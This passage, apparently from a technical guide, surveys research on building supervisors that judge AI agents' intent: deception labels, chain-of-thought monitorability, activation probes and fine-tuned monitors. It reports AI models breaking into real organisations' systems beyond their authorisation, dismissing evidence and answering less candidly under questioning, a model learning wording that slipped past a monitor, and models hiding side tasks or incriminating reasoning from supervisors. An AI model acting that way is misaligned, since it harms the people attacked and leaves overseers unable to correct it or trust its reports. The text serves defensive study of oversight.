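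The experiment also works on language models to some extent. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple.

Another trial had a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In both cases, the extra sentence changed more than the outcome being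 tested. An annotator with a single transcript can't run such experiments, so a label that depends on the model's reasons will often require running the model again.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who could predict everything a person will do still could not deduce the person's goals, even with unlimited experiments. The paper is about humans, but the proof doesn't depend on that. It divides an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

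Take an agent that can either ask the user about the branches or delete them. The table gives three possible agents.

| Agent | Value it puts on asking | Value it puts on deleting | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option it values most | Asks |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option it values least | Asks |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Asks whatever the values are | Asks |

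The anti-rational agent would prefer to delete the branches, but it reliably picks the option it likes least, so it behaves like the rational one. In general, if a planner with reward R produces some behaviour, the opposite planner with reward −R produces the same behaviour. The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so observing the agents in a new situation wouldn't distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out implausible ones such as the anti-rational agent. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, and the habit with no goal has one of the shortest descriptions available. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to include how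 the person falls short of rationality. The results hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which a favoured explanation is short.

People nonetheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rational behaviour that they did not learn from observation. Ward's experiment relies on such an assumption, because it is guaranteed to reveal what the agent intends only if the agent responds to every change in its surroundings in the way that best serves its goals. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 comes close to this, but acknowledge it is unclear how far the assumption holds for language models.

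The labelling guide should include the assumptions annotators use to judge intent. One such assumption might be that a model which used a command correctly earlier in the session understands what the command does. Annotators who share an assumption will agree more often, but they will also make the same mistake if it is false, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

### Why labels of deception are unreliable

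Deception is a useful test case because a lie differs from an honest error only in what the speaker believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined the examples that researchers use to test deception detectors. They focused on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome, and concluded that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label.

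Some misleading behaviour comes from habit rather than strategy. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect this was a habit of harsher wording rather than planned concealment, because the training was so narrow, but they would want to investigate before labelling it.

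In other examples, the model may be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, in a reply full of stage directions such as "I snap to attention". This answer would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. When they asked it what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, it very often said AI safety researcher, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users.

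A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, when Gemini had adopted a character for MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, its statements about its identity were false but sincere.

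The chain of thought can resolve many of these cases, and Smith and colleagues consider it a sound source of labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out their plans. But this method labels any deception that a model does not write down as honest. This is especially misleading when the supervisor also reads the chain of thought, because its verdicts then depend on the same text as the labels, and it could score perfectly while missing every unwritten deception.

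Smith and colleagues found that other ways round the problem also depend on establishing what the model believes. Labelling statements the model knows to be false, instead of labelling deception, still requires this. Developers can try to give a model a chosen belief by training it on invented documents, but then they have to check whether the model adopted it. Transcripts of agents are more promising than conversations because an agent's actions can contradict what it claims to believe, which provides stronger evidence. However, behaviour in real use also has more possible explanations.

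Smith and colleagues compare this with studying animals. Someone who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes, and it's usually safe to assume that an animal wants food or safety. With language models, observers are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, which is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### Cases that only look deceptive

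Labelled examples should include some that resemble deception but aren't. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such examples. They took two deception probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tested them on text that deceived nobody. In these tests the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", reciting a line as an actor, or translating somebody else's lie into Spanish.

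Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcasm, the game answers and the recited lines as deceptive. They did better on translations and paraphrases, flagging less than 36%. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs about the world, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the statements, while the probe trained on simple true and false statements flagged 4%. The choice of training examples largely determined what each probe flagged as deceptive.

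This test used two probes on one Llama model. A supervisor that can read the instruction "you are an actor rehearsing a dramatic scene" might do much better. It should still be tested on the same cases, because they take little effort to write and a supervisor that fails them has learned to recognise the style of deceptive text rather than the intent.

Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers who use words like "deception" should define the behaviour in measurable terms and state what the definition excludes. They should write down two to five other explanations, such as confusion or instruction-following, and test them. To claim why a model did something, researchers need an experiment that changes the suspected cause and finds the predicted change in behaviour. Evidence of what the model did can still justify monitoring it, even without an explanation of why.

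### Intent labels as predictions

One objection to these demands is that words like "intent" and "deception" are useful shorthand, and insisting on precise definitions slows down urgent work. Gupta and colleagues accept the shorthand as long as each study defines its terms. Smith and colleagues defend it more fully, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Programmers do this when they say that a model "thinks" they are using one tool when they are using another, then correct the prompt and get better results.

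An intent label summarises predictions about what the agent would do in other situations. Calling the database flaw deliberate means predicting that the agent would leave it in place even if the documentation warned about it, and that it would take other chances to escape. Calling it a mistake means predicting that the agent would fix the code once someone pointed out the problem. Developers can test both predictions, and the results matter to them more than whether a model "really" has intentions.

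This also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result less of a problem for supervision. The rational and anti-rational agents in the table always behave identically, so a supervisor that confuses them makes no wrong predictions about their behaviour. The confusion would matter to someone who wanted to give the agent what it values, as Armstrong and Mindermann did.

Intent is harder to label when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation developers have tested but different behaviour in some they haven't. For example, a model might behave well out of conviction or because it expects a test. Developers who treat labels as predictions still face this difficulty, but they know to look for evidence in situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

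### Telling recklessness from concealment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such evidence. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

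The investigators reran the models from various points in the transcripts after editing the evidence the models saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it went on attacking much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weaker grounds for that belief should have made an attack less likely. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Unlike Mythos 5, it attacked significantly less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

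Concealment would have left other evidence, but Anthropic found no attempt to cover up the attacks or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It therefore described the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased. However, when investigators questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. That raises doubts about its candour under questioning, but doesn't show that it concealed anything during the attack. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

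These incidents show a gap in the definition based on knowledge. A model that reasons its way to dismissing the evidence can break into a real company without strictly knowing that it is doing so. Annotators therefore need a label for recklessness, between "mistake" and "deliberate".

### A labelling sheet

Annotators will agree more often if they answer several narrow questions instead of choosing one overall label for intent. The sheet below applies to a single action, or a short series of actions with one effect, because a long session may contain honest work, a mistake and a deliberate violation.

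| Question | Possible answers | Evidence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the action do, or what would it have done? | A one-sentence description | Commands, file contents and results |
| Did it violate the specification or exceed what the user authorised? | Yes, naming the rule or limit; no; undetermined | The specification and the user's messages |
| What did the model know about the violation? | Knew; disregarded clear evidence; did not know; undetermined | Reasoning text, information the model had read, earlier actions |
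| What was the model trying to achieve? | A named outcome; undetermined | Reasoning text, and reruns that fix the outcome |
| Did it try to hide what it did? | Yes; no sign of it; undetermined | Altered records, and statements that contradict its actions |

The overall label follows from the answers. A violation is deliberate if the model knew about it, reckless if it disregarded clear evidence, and a mistake if it did not know. For every answer except "undetermined", the annotator should quote the lines that support it. The model's own explanations count as evidence but are not sufficient alone, given what Anthropic found when it relied on them. The annotator should also note any answer that depends on reruns or follow-up questions, because a supervisor that sees only the transcript will not have that evidence.

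Annotators will guess unless "undetermined" is an accepted answer. In the database example without the incriminating line, the annotator can record a violation and mark the model's knowledge as undetermined. The example is still useful for training a supervisor to block unsafe code, but it should not be labelled as innocent behaviour in the training data, since nobody has established that it was innocent.

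Fixed answers are also safer than a score from 0 to 100, because results can depend on how a cut-off is applied. Gupta and colleagues used a cut-off of 30 to count the misaligned responses in a set that an AI judge had scored for alignment. About 27% counted as misaligned if a score of exactly 30 passed, and 42% if it did not.

The control cases go into the same batch, unmarked. They should include sarcasm, fiction, recitation, translation and honest errors, each matched where possible with a deceptive example similar in topic, length and tone. Gupta and colleagues use the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" in a scene an actor is rehearsing. A good deceptive counterpart would be an agent that sends the same false excuse to a real teacher. If annotators label the rehearsal as deceptive, the guide needs rewriting before anyone trains a supervisor on their labels.

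Two annotators should label every item separately, at least in the trial batch. The percentage of matching labels can overstate their reliability when most items are acceptable. Suppose each annotator finds a violation in 10% of items and they agree on 90% of all items. Two people who applied labels at random in those proportions would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

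An example can be faulty even when agreement on its label is high. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement with human judgements. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact the model was supposed to be lying about. One prompt asked the model to give the tax authority a client's certificate for a $50,000 donation. The client had never made the donation, but this was stated in the judge's notes and not in the prompt. Annotators who read those notes could all agree that the model had helped with a fraud it could not have known about. Annotators should therefore answer the question about knowledge using only the information the model was given.

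When annotators disagree, the remedy depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether there was a violation, the specification is probably unclear and should be revised. If they agree on the violation but not on what the model knew, they should compare the lines they quoted, since one of them may have missed something. If both have read the same lines and still disagree, the label should be "undetermined", because a majority vote would train the supervisor to be more certain than the evidence justifies.

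## Choosing what the supervisor reads and training it

Once developers have labelled examples, they must still decide what the supervisor will read, since it can't judge evidence it isn't given. They must also decide whether to give an existing model written instructions or train one on the examples.

### Four kinds of evidence

A supervisor can read the supervised model's output alone, or it can read the user's messages and the model's actions, with or without the model's chain of thought. It can also work from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The table illustrates each input using the branch deletion described earlier.

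| Input | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | The command deletes branches on a shared server | The same command is fine if the user asked for it | One short text to read |
| User's messages and actions | The user asked only to "clean up old branches" | An honest mistake and a deliberate overreach look alike | A second model reads the whole session |
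| Chain of thought | Whether the agent wrote that the branches were its own | The agent may omit its real reasons or argue itself into an error | More text to read, which the developer must keep |
| Activations | Whether the agent's internal state fits the claim that it did only what the user asked | The score comes without an explanation | Little computing, but the developer needs access to the model's internals |

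A supervisor can judge from the output alone when the standard concerns the output itself, such as a ban on instructions for making nerve agents, but it needs more when the same words can be honest or dishonest. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had that goal and was lying, the other was telling the truth, and nobody could have told their answers apart by reading them.

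A supervisor that reads both the user's messages and the agent's actions can compare what the user requested with what the agent did. Hollinsworth's team tested this in SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows instructions to complete a hidden side task. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the supervisor gives a randomly chosen hidden-task step a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best supervisor that read the session without the agent's reasoning reached 0.977.

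A supervisor can learn much less from actions when the misconduct lies in a judgement rather than a visible deed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests on small models that pass text through the same layers several times, which lets them do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For one model with 2.6 billion parameters, a supervisor that saw only actions scored about 96% on a task about legal judgements but about 4% on tasks about health and safety. Overall, it scored much lower than supervisors that read the chain of thought.

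In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), reading the agent's reasoning helped when the agent had mentioned its side task there but had not yet acted on it. The study still used only actions in its main tests, because reasoning may be missing or may not match what the model is really doing.

### What the chain of thought adds

Reading the chain of thought works only if the model needs written reasoning and the supervisor can follow it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds three conditions. The text must reflect what the model actually computed, the supervisor must be able to spot harmful behaviour in the text, and it must do so better than it would from the actions alone. If one condition fails, the ones after it no longer matter.

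The text can fail to reflect the model's actual computation in several ways, and no single test detects all of them. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. The misleading-hint tests described earlier can detect this. The text may also give the model room to compute something the words don't describe, so researchers alter the text and check whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the words say. Finally, the exact wording may contain a hidden code, in which case a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning will make the model perform worse.

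A supervisor can miss what influenced a model even when told what to look for. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a supervisor based on GPT-5 received the full chain of thought and a description of the exact nudge that might have swayed the model, but it could still miss nudges that had changed the model's behaviour. Its verdicts agreed with those of human readers 88% of the time, so people reading the same text would mostly have missed these nudges too.

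Sincere reasoning can also mislead. In the security incidents described earlier, the models' own reasoning led them to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Davies and Bearman warn that a supervisor may accept such biased reasoning even though nobody tried to fool it. One precaution is to have the supervisor first judge the action without the reasoning, then read the reasoning and explain any change of verdict.

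Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer an explanation for why reading the reasoning works well in some studies and badly in others. Ordinary training shapes a model's reasoning to produce outputs that earn high rewards, but does nothing to preserve the details that only a supervisor needs to predict whether an output is acceptable. Developers make this worse when, to save money, they train a model to reason briefly. Anwar's team shortened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning this way and had another model rate how complete and readable it was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

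They then tried to restore the lost information without telling the model what any supervisor looks for. For each request, the model makes several attempts. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward for an attempt is

log P(output | request, its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | request, reasoning) over all the attempts]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning makes no difference to the output, the reward is zero. Another constraint discourages the model from giving familiar phrases private meanings. On the science questions, this training recovered 56% of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost quality. Training a model against a supervisor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide what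 it is doing. This method avoids that danger because the reward doesn't depend on a supervisor's verdict.

The quality of this evidence has declined in the newest models. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* rated several of the best models of the time as highly monitorable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding that Astra was also harder to monitor with full context, so reading the actions alongside the reasoning did not make up for the loss.

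OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still describes Argon's reasoning as legible and informative.

The chain of thought can still be useful. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI believes its supervisor would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running. But developers should treat the reasoning as evidence that may weaken with each new model. Davies and Bearman recommend measuring "uplift" separately for each kind of threat. Uplift is the improvement in detection when a supervisor reads the reasoning as well as the actions. A developer can measure it by running the same supervisor on the labelled sample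 from the previous section, with and without the reasoning. If uplift shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or supervisors have become better at reading actions.

### Reading the model's activations

Having a second model read everything takes a lot of extra computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the increase at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their alternative reuses computation the main model has already done. A copy of the main model's final layer, retrained to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. They estimate that this method adds about 4%, though the figure is illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

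A linear probe takes even less computation, about 0.1% of the main model's by Cunningham's team's estimate. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Averaging the activations over a long prompt worked badly because the harmless text outweighed a short dangerous passage. A running average solved this. The probe scores each token (a word or part of one), and the running score becomes the average of that score and the previous running score. The highest running score in the prompt determines the verdict. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's size.

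Developers can also use a method that takes little compute as a first stage and send only doubtful cases to a second stage that takes more. The average compute per case is then the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of cases sent on. If the first stage is a retrained layer that uses 4% of the main model's compute, the second uses as much as the main model, and 5% of harmless prompts are sent on, the total for harmless prompts is about 9% of the main model's compute. However, the second stage cannot catch harmful cases that the first lets through, and Cunningham's team did not test their methods against people who were trying to fool them. Their classifiers also read only prompts, so although they can detect a user who wants help with a weapon, they cannot detect a model that goes beyond an innocent request.

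Hollinsworth's team applied probes to the model's own conduct. They avoided the problem of labelling deception by training on statements the model believes to be false. They could label most of their 163,016 training transcripts from the text, for example because the assistant contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation. To judge an agent, the researchers add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the agent's answer as "No." and the probe scores the activations for signs of a falsehood. They repeat the process with "Yes." and take the difference between the scores, which cancels out anything in the session that would raise both.

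In SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best supervisor that read the text of the actions. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that produce far too many false alarms for practical use. The gap was much larger at a useful threshold. With each method allowed to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than Kimi K3, a large model reading the transcript. The comparison left out supervisors that read the chain of thought, so it doesn't show that probes are better than those.

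The probes also detected some lies that no text could reveal. The team tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and for five of them the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. But comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny the lie gave a similar median result, so the probe added little there. One of the eight recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users who asked the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may in some sense believe it has no such goal. A probe reads the model's state at that moment, so it can miss a goal that becomes active only in another setting.

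A probe also misses true but misleading statements, and it needs a suitable question. In a second set of tests with long sessions, the question about unrequested actions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked about a hidden side task instead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that probes can become outdated when developers update the model being probed. It also cites a case in which an AUC of 0.998 did not show that the probe had identified malicious content.

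The user's messages and the supervised model's actions are the best inputs for a first version, because developers can collect them for any model and people can check the supervisor's verdicts against them. The chain of thought is worth adding if a trial shows that it improves the verdicts. A probe makes most sense for developers who run the supervised model themselves and have too many sessions for a second model to read.

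### Prompting or fine-tuning

The easiest way to build a supervisor is to write instructions for an existing model, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. This needs no training examples, and developers can change the supervisor's criteria by editing the instructions. Fine-tuning can make the supervisor more accurate and harder to fool, but it needs labelled examples of bad intent, which are scarce. The shortage would matter less if examples of one problem also taught a supervisor to recognise another.

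Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, a transcript and the correct answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the models were trained only to predict that answer token. The supervisor's score is the probability it gives to "1", divided by the total probability it gives to "1" and "0".

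One supervisor was trained on artificial conversations to judge whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. It was then tested on agent transcripts, where it judged whether the agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. It achieved 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent transcripts. Examples of harmful users, which are easier to collect, can therefore help a supervisor recognise harmful agents. Adding them to a training set of agent transcripts also improved results, even at 14 cyberattack examples for each agent example.

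A supervisor's results can improve without it learning about harm. Training on film reviews, which Martin and Roger included as an unrelated task, improved results on a test of hidden reasoning. They attribute part of this improvement to the original model's very poorly calibrated scores on that test. However, changing the wording of the question or the form of the answer did not affect the trained supervisors' results, so they had not merely memorised a format.

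The one-token training also helped when the supervisor reasoned before answering, even though the training examples contained no reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on cyberattacks, the AUC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94, meaning it ranked a good and a bad transcript in the wrong order 6% of the time instead of 16%. The trained model detected suspicious side tasks more consistently and was more likely to give a high score to those it detected. Reinforcement learning on the same task produced similar results, and one-token training followed by reinforcement learning did best.

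Martin and Roger also trained a model without correct labels. They had the model reason about each transcript, used its verdicts as labels for one-token training, and repeated this five times. This worked almost as well as training on the true labels. The risk for judgements of intent is that a model that consistently misreads some kind of case will label it wrongly in every round.

Training on one task also caused two failures. In "overflowing", the supervisor applies a broader rule than the one in its instructions. After training on cyberattacks, it also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation when the question was only about cyberattacks. In "sticking", the supervisor ignores a new question. When asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes to conversations about cyberattacks, although the original model had answered correctly. A supervisor that sticks might keep enforcing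 old rules, like the models that kept confirming outdated facts.

Training the supervisor on ordinary instruction-following as well largely corrected both failures, but slightly reduced accuracy. The order matters because training usually averages the error over all the tokens in a batch, and a classification example contributes one token while an ordinary answer contributes thousands. In one run, Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million others. The classification training had little effect when they shuffled the two together, but most of its benefit survived when they did it first. Giving the classification tokens more weight also worked.

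These results come almost entirely from one family of models. In a preliminary test on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that always reasons before answering, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent. Developers using other models should therefore check for both failures by asking the trained supervisor unrelated questions about familiar transcripts.

### A very small specialist

An experiment shared on an online forum suggests how small a trained supervisor might be. The experimenter fine-tuned two copies of the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, one on 5,000 examples of insecure code and the other on 5,000 examples of secure code. Training on insecure code can make a model misaligned in other ways too. The experimenter then trained a 2-billion-parameter scorer on about 1,800 leftover code examples to give insecure code 100 points and secure code 0.

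The surprising result came from everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy. The two copies of Gemma answered them subtly differently, and the scorer gave higher scores to the misaligned copy, which had been trained on insecure code. In one comparison, it gave the misaligned copy 47 points and the other 12, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from instructions, gave both 15. Before its training, the scorer, a 2-billion-parameter model, could not tell the copies apart. Across the whole test, however, the gap between the copies' average scores was small relative to the spread of the scores, by the usual standard. On code, the scorer picked out the misaligned copy's answer in about 66% of pairs, and Sonnet in about 64%.

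The test needed the copy trained on secure code as a control. In an earlier attempt, the experimenter had compared a misaligned model with the original, and the judge appeared to work well. But it was detecting fine-tuning of any kind, and it flagged a harmlessly fine-tuned model just as often. Anyone who tests a supervisor on models made misaligned by training needs a similar control.

The scorer also missed whole classes of flaws. Its training examples contained no code that runs arbitrary text as a program, and it rated such code as secure, while Sonnet correctly flagged it. It also rated code with hardcoded passwords as secure, because some of the "secure" training examples contained them. The experiment covered only one supervised model and one known cause of misalignment, and the scorer was trained on the same collection of code as the models it judged. The results support trying specialized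 scorers that are cheap to run alongside a general supervisor, but not relying on one alone.

### Supervisors that read a written policy

Some developers combine fine-tuning with written instructions. They train a model on many different rules, each supplied with the material to judge, so that it learns to apply whatever rule it is given. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is the best-known example. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists two versions, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, both free to download. *CourtGuard* (2026) puts the policy in the developer message and the request and response in the user message. The model then reasons about them and returns a verdict.

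Later systems differ in how much of the policy users can change. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify which categories of unsafe content to look for and how sensitive to be. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy of more than 80 types of risk, which a developer can narrow, extend or supplement with new rules at the time of use. Its training data includes altered policies with labels to match. This discourages the model from sticking to one policy, because it can't get those examples right by remembering how it judged the same content before.

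Following a policy accurately is still difficult. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. The models had to name exactly which rules each conversation violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditions made rules depend on one another. Its success rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety.

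These figures overstate the difficulty for a supervisor that only allows or blocks, because they count a whole answer as wrong if it contains an error on any rule. If errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get the full set right in about 54% of cases (0.97²⁰). By the same calculation, 35.3% corresponds to about 95% per rule and 12.9% to about 90%. The decline is still a concern for judging intent, because Anthropic's rules for Claude Code are about as numerous and have exceptions that depend on what the user authorised. Developers can make such a policy easier to apply by stating each exception next to the rule it modifies and by asking the supervisor about important rules separately.

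### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained supervisor can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Existing supervisors have learned from huge collections of known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out certain kinds of failure. They then tested these supervisors on seven of the missing kinds, including extreme flattery, scheming, and lying about whether a software tool had worked.

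Each supervisor was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. One based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations, but on average only 39% of the unfamiliar kinds. It caught fewer than 1% of the lies about failed or missing tools. The training conversations that involved tools were safe, and the tools in them always worked, so the supervisor had apparently learned that conversations with tools are safe.

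Feng and colleagues therefore added detectors that ask whether a conversation resembles the training data. One measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. This worked well for flattery, where many words are unusual, and badly for lies about tools, where only a few are. Another uses the activations. If x stands for the activations of a new conversation, and μ and Σ for the average and the covariance of those of safe training conversations, the distance is

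D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This measures how far x lies from the average and gives more weight to differences in directions where safe conversations hardly vary. The researchers multiplied the detector's score by a constant and added it to the supervisor's score. They chose the largest constant that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and did not use unfamiliar ones to adjust it.

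Adding the activation detector raised average detection of unfamiliar failures from 39% to 45%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 46%. In a separate comparison, a supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters and a detector did at least as well as one about twenty times larger without a detector. A detector is therefore an efficient addition, but even with one, more than half of the unfamiliar failures went undetected, as did almost all the lies about tools.

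Feng's team tried two alternatives, and neither solved the problem. First, they trained supervisors on six of the seven missing kinds and tested them on the remaining one. The extra variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but for most kinds it added little beyond what the similarity between kinds would explain. Second, they gave a written set of principles to a model trained only to follow instructions, and it caught just 18% on average. It did better than the trained supervisor on hidden tool use, at 15% against 3%, perhaps because the principles covered cases that no training example did. This model was small and had no safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how gpt-oss-safeguard or the strongest general models would do.

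Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. The activation detector caused the combined supervisor to flag 98% of safe conversations that had been translated into Swahili, while the supervisor alone flagged none. Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the share flagged to 8% without reducing the detection of real failures. A detector of unfamiliar conversations is therefore better suited to sending them to a person than to blocking them, and those the person finds harmless can be added to the reference data.

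## Helping a weaker supervisor judge a stronger model

Sending unfamiliar cases to a person helps only if the person can judge them. When the supervised model is more capable than both the supervisor and the person, developers can try to compensate by having strong models argue about an output in front of the supervisor, using the weak model as a critic instead of a judge, breaking the question into parts, or training a strong model on a weak one's labels. Most experiments with these methods tested whether supervisors recognise correct answers, and only a few came close to testing whether they recognise intent.

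### How the capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a supervisor's chances change as the supervised model gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between the two and had a range of language models play both roles against one another. From the results they calculated two ratings for each model, one for its skill as a supervisor and one for its skill at getting past a supervisor. The ratings work like the Elo ratings of chess players. If S is the supervisor's rating and M is the supervised model's, the supervisor wins with probability

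1 / (1 + 10^((M − S)/400))

The supervisor wins half the time when it and the supervised model have equal ratings, 24% of the time when the supervised model is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played about as well as anyone could. For oversight, it matters whether the supervisor's skill rises faster with general ability than the skill of the model trying to get past it.

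| Game | The supervisor's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both roles improve, supervisors faster | 13.5% |
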